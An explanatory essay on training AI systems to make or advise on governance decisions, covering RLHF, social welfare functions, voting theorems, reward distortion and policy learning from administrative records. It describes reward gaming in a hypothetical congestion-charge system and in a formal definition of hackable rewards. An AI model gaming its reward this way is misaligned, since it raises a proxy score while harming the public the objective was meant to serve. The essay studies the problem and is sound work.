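# Training AI systems to make good governance decisions

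## What governance decisions demand, and how machines are trained

A governance decision is a choice that someone makes for a group and that binds its members, including those who disagree. Examples include a parliament setting a tax, a health authority closing schools in an epidemic, and a government going to war. Machine learning is the branch of computer science in which systems acquire their behaviour from examples and feedback rather than from instructions written by a programmer. For some years, economists and computer scientists have studied whether machine learning can produce systems that make governance decisions well or help people do so. The question became more pressing once government offices began using chatbots, which run on large language models, programs that learn to continue text by training on enormous quantities of it.

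Training requires a goal and a signal of success. Both are easy to get in most fields where machine learning has done well. In government, people disagree about the goal, and it takes years to find out whether a decision succeeded.

### How a governance decision differs from other choices

A programmer who asks an AI system to repair a payroll program can run the new version, see within seconds whether the wages are right, and restore the old version if they aren't. A government that wants to raise the pension age can do very little of this.

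A new retirement age applies to both a bricklayer with a bad back and a professor who would happily work until eighty. Neither can opt out, and they may disagree even if they agree on every fact about pension finances. A patient choosing between two operations faces a simpler decision, because she lives with the result and her own preferences are the ones that count. Whoever decides for the bricklayer and the professor needs more than a correct calculation. They also need legitimacy, which is the right to have their decisions accepted by the people those decisions bind.

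The effects of a decision can also take decades to appear. A primary school reform may take twenty years to affect wages, and by then the ministers responsible have retired and several other reforms have made its effect harder to isolate. And a government usually makes each choice only once. In a given year, Sweden either raises the pension age or leaves it alone, so researchers can only estimate what would have happened under the other decision.

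People also change their behavior in response to governance decisions. After England began taxing houses by their number of windows in 1696, owners bricked windows up. Public consultations on planned reforms are a newer case. *Governments Are Using AI To Draft Legislation. What Could Possibly Go Wrong?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes how British officials used an in-house AI tool, Consult, to sort more than 50,000 responses on water reform into themes. According to the government, the sorting took about two hours and cost £240, and experts then spent 22 hours checking it. Chris Schmitz, a researcher at the Hertie School in Berlin, told Stokel-Walker that the harder problem is to stop people from gaming the process, and pointed to an AI tool that already helps Britons object to planning applications. If people use such tools to write their responses, a system trained on earlier responses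 would be sorting a different kind of text.

These difficulties are greater for some decisions than for others, so it matters a good deal what job a machine is supposed to do. A town that changes its parking charges, for example, can see the effect in a month and change them back.

### Three roles for a machine

The smallest job is to set one narrow rule. People fix the goal and the limits, and the system picks a number within those limits, such as the parking charge for each hour of the day or the income at which a subsidy starts to taper off.

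An adviser has a wider range of tasks but less power. It summarises, drafts and compares options, and a person chooses. *Could AI Help Improve How Public Policy Is Made?* (2025), from the American research institute RAND, describes a small experiment of this kind. Researchers had a language model propose a strategy against violent crime, play a set of "virtual stakeholders" who criticised it, accept the changes that improved overall satisfaction, and repeat the process. The result was more detailed and fitted the evidence better than the strategy the model produced when simply asked for one. RAND still considered such drafts fit only to start a discussion among people, and it had designed the experiment on the premise that a policy problem has no single right answer.

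A decider's choices take effect without anyone's approval. The Albanian government gave an AI system the title of minister in 2025, but officials elsewhere describe using AI almost entirely for advice.

Advice can still strongly shape a decision, though. *AI archetypes for policy analysis* (Leam, 2026) reports that Aleksei Turobov and Diane Coyle, at Cambridge, analysed 63 United Nations texts with four machine methods. They found no technical criterion for choosing among the methods, even though the choice shapes the evidence on which a government will act. *The silent coup* (Dunn, 2026) says that the British Treasury used AI to analyse departments' bids in its Spending Review of June 2025, and concludes that foreign software now helps to decide what the country spends on schools and hospitals. That conclusion goes further than the reported fact, since ministers still fought over the sums,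 but whoever summarises the bids for a minister has some influence over which ones look weak.

### Three ways to train

In supervised learning, a system receives many pairs (x, y) of a case and its answer, and adjusts its internal numbers to keep the average error between its own answer, f(x), and y small. Language models get most of their knowledge in much the same way, by learning to predict the next word of a text from the words before it.

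The Regulatory Policy Committee (2025), which scrutinises the British government's estimates of what new regulations will cost and achieve, is considering using its archive of past opinions as training data. The hope is that a drafting system would learn the standards the Committee applies in practice, beyond those in its written guidance. The Committee calls it "an open question" whether this would make the analysis more rigorous or only make the house style more convincing. The same doubt applies to any system that learns from past decisions. The "answer" in each example is what some body concluded at the time, so the system also learns that body's mistakes.

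Reinforcement learning needs no answers. The system tries an action, receives a number called the reward, and shifts towards actions that brought higher rewards. It ends up with a decision rule, a mapping from situations to actions. (Engineers call this mapping a "policy", which has nothing to do with the programmes of a government.) Training looks for the decision rule with the highest expected value of

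r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where each r is the reward at one step and γ, a number between 0 and 1, fixes how much later rewards count. With γ at 0.9 and one step a year, a benefit that arrives in twenty years weighs about 12 per cent of the same benefit today. An engineer who picks γ has therefore taken a position on how much the future matters, perhaps without noticing.

Suppose a city lets such a system set its congestion charge each hour. The objective, which training is meant to increase, is free-flowing traffic across the city. To represent that objective, the engineers might set the reward to minus the number of minutes drivers lose inside the charging zone. After thousands of hours, the system may have learned that a charge of £4 works better than £3 on a wet Monday morning. It may also have learned to set the charge so high that drivers avoid the zone and jam the streets around it. That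 would earn a high reward because few drivers would lose time inside the zone, even though traffic across the city would be worse.

The city's system learns from outcome feedback, a signal based on what happened after a decision. This suits congestion charging because the city can change the charge every hour and see the result the same day. A government can't try thousands of pension ages to train a system in the same way.

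Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, gets round the wait by asking people. Say the question is whether a city should freeze rents. A language model writes two answers and a rater picks the better one. From many thousands of such picks engineers train a second model, the reward model, to give every answer a score s. A common formula sets the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B at

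1 / (1 + e^−(s(A) − s(B)))

so that equal scores amount to a coin toss, and a lead of one point means that A wins about 73 per cent of the time. Reinforcement learning then pushes the language model towards answers with high scores, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the model's earlier behaviour.

The signal in RLHF is judgement feedback, which comes from people rating a system's outputs or choosing between them. Raters respond within minutes rather than waiting five years to see what the freeze did to the supply of flats, so the score reflects how good the advice looked at the time. Dunn describes language models as software built "not to calculate, but to convince", which is harsh but has some basis as a description of what RLHF rewards. It is out of date as a description of training as a whole, because AI companies also use reinforcement learning on mathematics and code,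 where a program can check the answer and a persuasive tone earns no reward.

### No compiler and no unit tests

Code is a useful comparison because it can be checked automatically. A compiler translates a program into a form the machine can run, and rejects it if it breaks the rules of the language. A unit test runs a small piece of the program and compares the result with a known answer. Together they give a training system a reliable reward millions of times, with very little computation.

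In *Is it time to start training AI in governance and policy-making?*, the forum writer ACCount (2025) argued for training AI systems to give more sensible and less harmful policy advice, even to a user who wants help with a really bad idea. ACCount reasoned that politicians probably consult AI systems already, though the allegations are hard to verify, and will do so more. In ACCount's view, telling politicians to stop won't fully work, and training the systems to refuse may not either. ACCount expected training for better advice to be far harder than reducing coding mistakes, because governance has "no compiler or unit tests to be the source of ground truth" and its experts disagree strongly enough to make human feedback dangerous to rely on. The case for trying anyway is that a major policy failure can do far more damage than a software bug.

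This argument about reducing harm depends only on people continuing to ask AI systems for advice. The systems don't have to govern better than people do. But the argument leaves out that better advice would probably attract more use, including from politicians who would otherwise have asked a civil servant.

"No compiler" is also a little too strong, because parts of the work can be checked. The Regulatory Policy Committee reports that its AI tool can establish whether an impact assessment followed the Treasury's official method for weighing costs and benefits. Stokel-Walker describes an Estonian who built an AI error-finder and caught a flaw in draft legislation that let online casinos escape tax, costing the state about €2 million a month. Both check whether a text does what its drafters intended. The Committee still relies on its own experts to judge whether the assumptions behind a cost-benefit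 analysis are defensible, which is the concern ACCount raises.

### What ministers and officials already do

Some of the use that ACCount found hard to verify is public because the users have talked about it. In August 2025 the Swedish prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, told the newspaper Dagens Industri that he quite often used AI tools for a "second opinion". He asks questions such as "What have others done? And should we think the complete opposite?" (Danh, 2025, *AI in government?*). His spokesman said that no sensitive information went into the tools, according to UNN's *We didn't vote for ChatGPT*. Tavares (2025), who runs a company that sells AI analysis of public policy, objected in *When Politicians Mistake AI Hype for Strategy* that voters expect leaders to weigh the evidence themselves, and called for purpose-built systems instead of consumer chatbots. Lawmakers confirmed Kristersson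 for a second term on 30 November 2026 (Cole, 2026, *Sweden set for new right-wing government as left fumbles grip on power*).

His questions also show why refusal is a weak remedy. A student writing an essay on pensions would ask the same ones.

Other politicians vary in how much they use AI. Kristen Michal, the Estonian prime minister, told Stokel-Walker that he uses it regularly. In Britain, the former technology secretary Peter Kyle asked ChatGPT for policy advice, while his successor Liz Kendall and the AI minister Kanishka Narayan had not used chatbots for ministerial business, according to a 2026 Tech.eu report based on a freedom-of-information request.

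Irish government departments tend to keep AI away from official documents, but almost every department sets different limits, The Irish Times found in April 2026 after reviewing ministers' answers to parliamentary questions. The Department of Finance rules out using AI for memos for the government and ministerial speeches. Agriculture permits no AI in policy documents. Transport allows it for first drafts of some official documents if staff review and approve the final text. The Department of Enterprise is the most permissive and lists "supporting decision making" among the general uses, but warns that staff must make their own value judgements. *Government departments deny using AI to answer questions from TDs* (Hosford, 2026) reports that in August departments were still saying officials could use certain tools, but not to generate answers for members of parliament or the press.

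By contrast, Britain's Ministry of Defence told parliament in April 2026 that officials may use approved AI tools to help draft policy and legislation, but remain responsible for the result (Pollard 2026, *Ministry of Defence*). Unnamed officials told Dunn that an act of parliament already contains text from a language model. In the autumn, Narayan ordered changes to guidance that had urged civil servants to limit their use of AI, as Koopman (2026) reported in *AI minister updates guidance after 'don’t thank ChatGPT' advice to civil servants*.

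A public dispute followed on 2 December 2026, when the Telegraph published a check of 260 British government documents from the previous four months. Pangram, a program that detects machine-written text, marked 7 per cent of them, or about 18, as wholly or partly written by AI. It scored one Ministry of Defence document at 85 per cent, and some from the foreign and environment ministries at over 70 per cent. The Russian newspaper Argumenty i Fakty relayed the figures.

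Asked about the report on the radio, Narayan said the percentage was probably the wrong thing to look at. Lynch's *AI minister says he's worried about risk of human extinction* reports that Narayan wanted AI to do basic research and writing "so that humans can focus on the judgment implicit in that writing". He has a point about the percentage. Mint's *Is AI writing taking over Westminster?* reports that when the same detector marked a Labour group's manifesto as mostly AI-written, the group said a co-author had used a chatbot to smooth two people's drafts into one voice. A score of 85 per cent is as consistent with that kind of copy-editing as with an official typing in a question and passing the answer up.

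But Narayan's defence assumes that judgement happens separately from the writing, and many people who draft policy find out what they think by drafting it. The Ministry of Defence, which had the highest score, would struggle to establish whether officials had done their thinking beforehand. Three weeks before the Telegraph's report, Thomas (2026) revealed in *UK MoD does not centrally track AI use in policy documents* that the ministry keeps no central record of such use and leaves individual staff to verify what the tools produce.

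## Choosing what the system should aim at

Reinforcement learning needs a single number to maximize. A tax reform leaves some people better off and others worse off, by different amounts, so someone has to decide before training how to combine millions of gains and losses into that number. Economists argued over how to do this long before machine learning existed, and most of what they worked out applies here.

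### Adding people up

A social welfare function is a formula that combines individual well-being scores into one score for the group. The utilitarian function adds the individual scores. The Nash function, named after the mathematician John Nash, multiplies them. The egalitarian function uses only the lowest score.

Suppose a country has three groups of equal size, and its government must choose between three versions of a tax reform.

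| Reform | Well-being of the three groups | Sum | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10, 10, 1 | 21 | 100 | 1 |
| B | 7, 7, 5 | 19 | 245 | 5 |
| C | 6, 6, 6 | 18 | 216 | 6 |

Reform A has the highest sum of the groups' figures, reform B the highest product and reform C the highest minimum. Three engineers could agree on every figure and still train systems that recommend different reforms, if each trained the system to maximize a different one of these measures.

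The product depends on proportions. Moving from B to A raises the first two groups by 43 per cent each but cuts the third by 80 per cent, and the product falls by more than half. (Designers of simulated economies have used a cousin of this formula, equality multiplied by productivity.)

All three functions sit on one scale. Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, use an older formula from economics that gives each person the score

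u^ρ / ρ

and adds up the scores, with log u as the score when ρ is 0. Setting ρ to 1 gives the sum. Setting it to 0 ranks options exactly as the product does. Far below zero, the worst-off person counts for nearly everything and the ranking approaches the egalitarian one. (Their u measures how accurately a training set reflects a person's preferences, which is a long way from how well the person lives, but the arithmetic is the same.) With the figures above, A comes first when ρ is higher than about 0.65, C when it is lower than about −3.1, and B everywhere in between. A designer who has no idea which ρ is right, but doubts that it's an extreme one, has a decent reason to settle on B.

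Governments already pick such numbers. The 2022 edition of the Green Book, the British Treasury's manual for weighing costs and benefits, suggests a figure of 1.3 to analysts who adjust for income. This is equivalent to setting ρ at −0.3, with income in place of well-being. A pound for a household on half the median income then counts about two and a half times as much as a pound for a household on the median. A utilitarian can accept that number as an estimate of how quickly extra money stops mattering as people get richer. Someone who values equality for its own sake would want a further adjustment.

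So far a 7 for one group has meant the same as a 7 for another. If the third group's well-being had been measured in units a tenth of the size, its figures would be 10, 50 and 60, and C would have the highest sum, at 72. B would still have the highest product. But the product depends on where zero lies. If 10 is added to every figure in the table, A has the highest product, 4,400 against 4,335 for B, though nobody's gains or losses have changed. A survey that asks people to rate their lives out of ten doesn't establish whether the units are the same size for each group or where zero lies.

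The best-known argument for the sum is a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. If the group's preferences between risky prospects obey the standard axioms of rational choice under uncertainty, and the group is indifferent whenever every member is, then the group's score has to be a weighted sum of the members' utilities. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) use this theorem to justify working with weighted sums in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*. The theorem doesn't fix the weights, though, and an egalitarian can reject the first premise. If two patients need the only kidney, many people think a coin toss is fairer than giving it to one of them outright, even though the expected sum is the same.

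A designer can also maximise the sum while setting a floor for each group. Wojtowicz and colleagues derive training methods that maximise total welfare subject to a limit on how much harm any person or group suffers. If the government requires every group to end up with at least 4, A is ruled out and B has the highest remaining sum. Constitutional rights work in a similar way, and a floor is probably easier to defend in public than a value of ρ.

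### What Arrow's theorem rules out

No instrument measures well-being directly, and governments mostly learn what people want from votes. A vote records only how people rank the options. The first two groups rank A above B above C, and the third ranks them in reverse, so A wins any majority vote. A would still win if it gave the groups 8, 8 and 0, even though that total is lower than the total for B or C.

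In other cases majority rule gives no answer. Suppose a third of voters rank a rent freeze first, housing benefit second and new building third. Another third rank benefit first, building second and the freeze third, and the rest rank building first, the freeze second and benefit third. A majority then prefers the freeze to benefit, benefit to building, and building to the freeze, each by two to one. Political scientists call this a Condorcet cycle: majority preferences form a loop even though each voter's ranking is consistent.

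In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that a cleverer rule can't solve this problem. He considered rules that turn any set of individual rankings of three or more options into a consistent group ranking, and he set two conditions. If everyone prefers X to Y, the group should too. The group's order of X and Y should also depend only on how people order X and Y, not on what they think of a third option Z. The only rules that meet both conditions copy the ranking of a single person, the dictator.

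The theorem assumes that the rule uses only rankings. It doesn't apply to the sum, the product or the minimum, because they use well-being figures that are comparable between people. Restricting the question can also avoid the problem. If the choice is how high to set a parking charge, and everyone likes a charge less the further it is from their own favourite, majority votes don't cycle and the median voter's favourite beats every other charge.

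The designer can instead give up the condition about third options. RLHF does this, though probably nobody intended it to. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) surveys work showing that RLHF's standard reward model ranks answers exactly as the Borda count does, provided it has unlimited comparisons and can give each answer any score. In a Borda count, each voter gives an option one point for every option they rank below it. This favours answers that nearly everyone finds acceptable over ones that some people love and others hate, and critics have long complained that it rewards blandness.

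It also makes the result depend on who wrote the options. Suppose three voters prefer X to Y and two prefer Y to X. X wins. Now add a slightly worse copy of Y, which every voter ranks directly below the original. X gets 6 points, Y gets 7, and Y wins, although nobody has changed their mind. This could happen often, because a language model asked for housing plans may well produce five versions of the same rent freeze. Halpern and colleagues describe a fix that gives less weight to answers that closely resemble others, but the engineers then have to specify when two answers count as nearly the same.

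### Why people have reasons to misreport

Allan Gibbard in 1973 and Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 proved that if a rule picks one winner from people's rankings without using chance, and at least three options can win, then either one voter dictates the outcome or in some situation a voter does better by misreporting their ranking. Training a system on responses to public consultations would give lobby groups another reason to slant their responses.

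Majority voting between two options gives people no reason to lie about their preferences, and neither does choosing the median on a single scale. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that, if people's utilities depend in a simple additive way on a fixed list of features, two other methods also give no one a reason to lie, and do what everyone wants when everyone agrees. One is the random dictatorship, which picks a person at random and follows their preferences. This would be absurd for a decision about war, but over ten thousand small rulings on parking permits it gives each resident a proportionate say. The other method takes a separate vote on each question and records only which side each person is on, so no one gains by exaggerating how strongly they feel.

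### Where intensity goes missing

That protection can reduce total well-being. Suppose plan X would give 60 per cent of a town 1 unit of well-being each, and plan Y would give the other 40 per cent 5 units each. X would comfortably win a vote, but it would produce 60 units per hundred residents, while Y would produce 200.

Asking people how much they stand to gain solves the problem only until the supporters of X learn that they can also answer 5. X then scores 300 and wins again.

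Raters who compare a chatbot's answers have less reason to lie, and their comparisons contain some information about how strongly they care, because people who care little often pick the option they like less. If the RLHF choice formula is applied to each resident of the town separately, someone with 1 to gain picks the plan that is better for them 73 per cent of the time, and someone with 5 to gain does so 99 per cent of the time. X then gets only 44 per cent of the choices, and Y wins. But if everyone becomes twice as decisive, X gets 53 per cent and wins. The information about intensity comes from people's mistakes, so there is less of it when they choose more reliably.

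In 2024 Vincent Conitzer, Rachel Freedman and colleagues argued in a position paper that social choice theory, the mathematical study of collective decisions, should guide how AI developers handle raters who disagree. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, then put a size on the loss of intensity. They define distortion as the highest average utility that a system could have achieved, divided by the average utility that the trained system does achieve, in the worst case. Utilities run from 0 to 1, and a parameter β expresses how decisive people are. If each person supplies one comparison, then no method, however much data it has, can guarantee a distortion below

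(β/2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β)

which for β = 5 is about 2.5.

The proof uses a small minority with a lot at stake. In a version with round numbers, a fifth of a town's residents would gain 1 from a bus to the hospital and nothing from any other project. The other four fifths would gain 0.1 from any other project and nothing from the bus. With β = 5, every project, including the bus, wins almost exactly half of its comparisons. But the average gain is 0.2 from the bus and 0.08 from any other project. If the list of projects is long, a system given only the comparisons can do no better than guess which one is the bus.

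For decisive raters, RLHF's distortion is at least about β, twice this limit. Another method, Nash learning from human feedback, reaches the limit exactly. Its name refers to Nash's idea of an equilibrium, not to the product of utilities. Two copies of a model compete to give the answer that people prefer, and training stops at a mixture of answers that no other mixture beats on average. In the housing cycle, that means recommending each of the three plans a third of the time. A chatbot can do that across thousands of users, but a parliament passes one housing law, and choosing it by lot would be hard to explain to the people who lose out.

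Gölz and colleagues also found a much worse case, in which the penalty for drifting from earlier behaviour makes RLHF's distortion grow exponentially with β. Suppose nearly all the comparisons involve a popular plan c, which the untrained model almost never proposes. A tiny minority loves plan b, and everyone else slightly prefers plan a to plan b. If b beats c a little more often than a does, b gets the higher reward. The penalty keeps the model from moving far enough to propose c, so it recommends b, although plan a would give far more average utility.

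Researchers disagree about how much this matters in practice. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, a reply by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, again including Haghtalab, focuses on the mismatch between the comparison data and the model's own earlier outputs, and analyses RLHF with a cap on extreme rewards. Its subtitle calls RLHF "a decent utilitarian aligner". The exponential case does look contrived, but the hospital bus example looks realistic, since councils deal every week with small groups who have a great deal at stake.

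One proposed remedy is to give different groups different answers. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, took ratings of four coffees from 3,369 people, turned each person's ratings into one simulated comparison, and trained systems to serve coffee. Average distortion in the worst-served group was 1.28 when everyone got the same mixture and 1.08 when the mixture depended on age, expertise and other group memberships. Serving coffee at random scored 1.12, so the single mixture did worse on this measure than random choice. Governance decisions seldom allow a different answer for each group. A state can sometimes let each town set its own parking charge, but it can't give each citizen a separate retirement age or go to war for some citizens and not others.

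Collecting more comparisons from each person looks more promising. Halpern and colleagues compare an option that gives everybody a utility of 2 with one that gives half the people 3 and the other half 1. The sums are equal, but the first option has the higher product. A single comparison per person can't reveal this difference, because an indifferent population and an evenly split one both produce a tie. Under fairly mild assumptions, two comparisons per person are enough to identify the types of people in the population, which would let a designer optimise any of the three welfare functions. This suggests that much of the loss comes from how little feedback companies collect from each person, though collecting more doesn't help with exaggeration.

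The usual methods of training a reward model can score answer Y above answer X even when every rater prefers X. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) proved this in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* for reward models that compute each score as a weighted sum of an answer's features. The same few weights have to fit all the comparisons at once, so training may get a unanimous comparison wrong in order to fit many others more closely. Every standard voting rule avoids this error. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) offers a training method that produces fewer such reversals than the standard one, on both synthetic and real preferences.

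### Goodhart's law

The right formula isn't enough, because a system learns from whatever stands in for well-being in the data. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart remarked that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once a government uses it for control. The usual version today is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

In the early 2000s the British government told English hospitals to deal with nearly all emergency department patients within four hours of arrival. Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood described in 2006 how some hospitals, because the clock started only when a patient came inside, left patients waiting in ambulances until staff were confident of meeting the target. Others drafted in extra staff and cancelled operations while officials were measuring waits. Waits still fell sharply, and the economists Jonathan Gruber, Thomas Hoe and George Stoye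 later found that fewer of the affected patients died. Goodhart's law is a reason to expect gaming, but it doesn't prove that targets are useless.

*The Compliance Gap* (2026) repeats a formal definition from 2022. A reward R is hackable, relative to the true utility U, if the system could switch from one decision rule to another and raise R while lowering U. The hospitals' practice of holding patients in the car park is an example of such a switch. To prevent this, R must never rank one decision rule above another that has higher U, for any two rules the system might learn. This condition would be hard for any government statistic to meet.

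The risk of gaming grows with the number of actions searched. A hospital manager thinks of a few ways to game a target, and some of the nurses object, while a system in training tries millions of actions with no colleagues to object. Designers can make gaming harder by combining several measures and keeping one out of training as a check, but an extensive search may still find exploits that all of them miss.

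### Measured welfare, votes or expert approval

Designers therefore have three candidates for the objective, and each has a proper use.

Measured welfare is the only one of these targets that reflects how much people gain or lose. It also forces the designer to write down ρ, or the floor, where critics can see it and object. Whether any such formula can capture what people value is a separate dispute. Measured welfare works best where effects appear quickly in units that few people contest, such as minutes lost in traffic, and worst in areas like pensions.

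The case for votes rests on legitimacy more than accuracy. People who lose a vote had the same say as everyone else, and nobody had to tell them what their well-being was worth. Researchers have trained a system with majority vote as its objective, but it would share the fault of the town's vote, because a majority with little at stake outvotes a minority with a great deal at stake. RLHF resembles voting but lacks most of its legitimacy, because a small set of raters supplies the comparisons and the people affected by the resulting advice never chose those raters.

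Expert approval is fast, and an expert can judge a plan that no one has tried. It suits questions such as whether a cost estimate rests on sound assumptions. *Against Coercion* (2026) objects that ordinary RLHF raters often can't assess a complex argument, so the training rewards formatting and apparent confidence. Experts should be harder to fool about the facts, at least in their own field. But they have no special authority over how much the third group's loss should count. If they disagree about that, averaging their ratings only hides the disagreement.

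*AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) argues that the choice of training objective is a collective decision, as is the earlier choice of whether to build the system at all. It proposes that the public decide how much weight each group's preferences get, for instance through a deliberative council with expert advisers. The council would again face the problem in Arrow's theorem, because it needs a rule for choosing the rule. Parliaments face the same problem. In practice, they use a procedure that most people already accept, and they can change the result later.

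It seems sensible to let elected bodies choose the social welfare function (the formula that combines each group's welfare into one score) and any minimum level of welfare, to use measured welfare to judge narrow rules whose effects appear quickly, and to have experts check claims about causes. A system that only advises may not need a social welfare function at all. Engineers could reward it for correctly predicting that reform A leaves three groups with welfare of 10, 10 and 1, and a minister who prefers A would then have to defend leaving the third group at 1.

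## Learning from past policies and live trials

Once a government has chosen an objective, an AI system needs evidence about which decisions advance it. Employment offices, courts and tax authorities already have a lot of this evidence, in files on millions of people that record what an official decided and often what happened next. A system trained on these files can learn from past outcomes without waiting for new ones. But officials didn't make those decisions at random, so simply comparing outcomes can be misleading.

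### Correcting for who got help

Suppose an employment office has files on 200 people. Half are high-need, with few qualifications or a long spell out of work, and half are low-need. The office gave most of the places on a job programme to the high-need group.

| Group | In the programme | Found work | Not in the programme | Found work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-need | 80 | 32 (40%) | 20 | 4 (20%) |
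| Low-need | 20 | 14 (70%) | 80 | 48 (60%) |
| Everyone | 100 | 46 (46%) | 100 | 52 (52%) |

In each group, participants found work more often than non-participants. Overall they found it less often, because most of them came from the group that struggles to find work anyway. This is an example of confounding, where a factor that affects who gets help, in this case need, also affects the result. A system that learned only from the overall figures would recommend closing the programme.

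Inverse-probability weighting corrects for this. It divides each person's result by the chance that someone like them would get the treatment they got. A high-need person had an 80 per cent chance of a place, so each high-need participant counts as 1.25 people. A low-need person had a 20 per cent chance, so each low-need participant counts as five. The participants who found work then add up to 32 × 1.25 + 14 × 5 = 110 out of 200, which suggests that 55 per cent would find work if everyone took part. The same calculation for non-participants gives 4 × 5 + 48 × 1.25 = 80, or 40 per cent if nobody took part. The estimated effect is therefore a gain of 15 percentage points, whereas the unweighted comparison showed a loss of 6.

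The same method can score any decision rule d that maps a person's characteristics X to a treatment. Its estimated value is

V(d) = (1/n) × Σ 1[Wᵢ = d(Xᵢ)] × Yᵢ / P(Wᵢ = d(Xᵢ) | Xᵢ)

where W is the treatment person i received and Y is the result. The term 1[…] equals 1 if the person happened to get what the rule would have given them, and 0 if not. The office can therefore score a rule it has never followed. For the rule "places for the high-need only", the formula uses the 80 high-need participants and the 80 low-need people who stayed out, and gives (32 + 48) × 1.25 = 100 out of 200, or 50 per cent.

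In 2018 the economists Toru Kitagawa and Aleksey Tetenov proposed computing this value for every permitted rule and choosing the rule with the highest value, a method they called empirical welfare maximisation. The office's budget and the law determine which rules are permitted, and the cost of each rule is subtracted from its value. If a place costs as much as the office would pay to raise one person's chance of work by 15 points, treating everyone has a value of 55 − 15 = 40, the same as treating nobody. Treating only high-need people has a value of 50 − 7.5 = 42.5, so the office would choose that rule.

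The learned rule will usually be somewhat worse than the best permitted rule, and the difference is its regret. Athey and Wager (2017), in *Efficient Policy Learning*, proved that, under certain conditions, regret shrinks in line with √(VC/n), where n is the number of people in the records and VC measures how complicated the permitted rules are. Four times as many files halve the bound. Kitagawa and Tetenov had already shown this for cases where the office knows everyone's chance of treatment. Athey and Wager extended it to cases where someone has to estimate those chances, by giving each person the score

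Γ = m₁(X) − m₀(X) + (Y − m_W(X)) × (W − e(X)) / (e(X)(1 − e(X)))

Here m₁ and m₀ are the predicted results with and without the programme, m_W is the prediction for the treatment the person got, and e is the estimated chance of getting a place. The score starts from the programme's predicted effect and corrects it using the weighted prediction error. Statisticians call the score doubly robust because its average is accurate in large samples if either the predictions or the estimated chances are accurate.

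Athey and Wager tested the method on GAIN, a Californian programme of classes and job-search help for people on welfare. Between 1988 and 1993, researchers chose by lottery who could enter, but the odds ranged from 50 to 86 per cent between counties, and earnings differed between counties too. Athey and Wager pooled 19,170 people from four counties and left out the county, which gave them confounded data with a known right answer. People who could enter earned $208 a quarter more than the others over nine years. Correcting with the true county odds reduced the difference to $146. The method, using 28 other facts about each person, estimated it at $141.

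Athey and Wager used race to correct their estimates of the programme's effects, because white registrants were more likely than others to get a place (81 per cent against 76) and earned more without one. They left race out of the rule for allocating places, since the law forbids using it there.

The learned rules were less reassuring because they could change with the data used. When the researchers allowed only one yes-or-no question per person and relearned the rule ten times, leaving out a different tenth of the data each time, six of the resulting rules gave places to high-school graduates and four gave them to people with children. An official would therefore struggle to justify the one-question rule to a rejected applicant. Rules with two questions were more stable.

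Weighting also assumes that, among people with the same recorded characteristics, chance decided who got a place. The files can't confirm this. If caseworkers picked their keenest clients and never recorded keenness, the 55 per cent figure is too high, and more files of the same kind won't correct it. *Identification and Inference for Welfare Gains without Unconfoundedness* (2022) addresses this less explored case, in which researchers can often give only a range for the gain. Weighting also requires every kind of person to have had some chance of each treatment. If only one of the 100 low-need people had entered the programme, that person would count as 100 people, and the estimate for the whole group would be either 0 or 100 per cent.

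Economists often make policy recommendations from such evidence. Opocher (2026), in *Producing Policy Recommendations*, counted 517 in 471 empirical papers from the American Economic Association's journals. He also points out that a bound on regret describes the average over all the samples researchers might have drawn. It doesn't measure how good the recommendation from a minister's one sample is.

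So far the objective has been a sum, so the office can score each person separately. If the objective is to reduce inequality, the value of one person's gain depends on everyone else's outcome. *Data-Automated Policy Learning for Nonlinear Welfare* (Ai, Wu and Zhang, 2026) extends the method to objectives like this, including the Gini coefficient (a standard measure of income inequality) and the burden on the worst-off share of hospital patients. A designer who rejects the utilitarian sum can therefore still learn from records. The procedure estimates the cut-offs these measures need, such as the median income under each rule, and uses the data to choose how complicated the rule should be.

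### Outcomes that nobody observed

Past decisions determine which outcomes anyone can observe and record. An American judge deciding whether a defendant should wait for trial at home or in jail has to predict what the defendant would do if released. If the judge chooses jail, nobody finds out whether the defendant would have come back to court. *The Selective Labels Problem* gives this difficulty its name.

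The people whose outcomes are missing may differ from the rest in ways the files don't record. Suppose judges release young defendants whose families come to court and jail young defendants who come alone. An algorithm trained on those released would learn that young defendants are fairly safe and be wrong about the ones who came alone.

Court records don't show whether a jailed defendant would have returned to court if released. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) gets around this problem with records from New York City, where chance largely decides which judge hears a case. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants and 18 of them fail to return, while a stricter judge releases 80 of a similar 100 and 14 fail to return. The algorithm starts with the lenient judge's 90 and jails the ten with the highest predicted risk. If eight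 of those ten were among the 18 who failed to return, the algorithm has released 80 people with ten failures, four fewer than the stricter judge. The lenient judge released all 90, so the records show whether each of them returned.

On the real data, the team estimated that an algorithm could cut crime by released defendants by about a quarter without jailing more people, or jail around 40 per cent fewer people without increasing crime. When they trained an algorithm to predict the judges' decisions instead, they concluded that judges treat noise as signal. They also warned that better predictions don't necessarily lead to better decisions, because a judge may care about things the algorithm doesn't predict, such as violence in particular or racial inequity.

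Other parts of government have the same gaps. A tax office finds evasion only where it audits. National decisions usually have no equivalent of the lenient judge. To learn what happens after a government declines to bail out its banks, a system would need a set of similar countries that had declined for reasons close to chance.

### The Lucas critique

In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas explained why even complete records can mislead. People act on what they expect the government to do, so a pattern in old records may disappear once the government acts on it. For example, data up to the 1960s linked higher inflation with lower unemployment. When governments later tolerated more inflation, workers and firms came to expect it and set wages and prices accordingly, and unemployment rose anyway.

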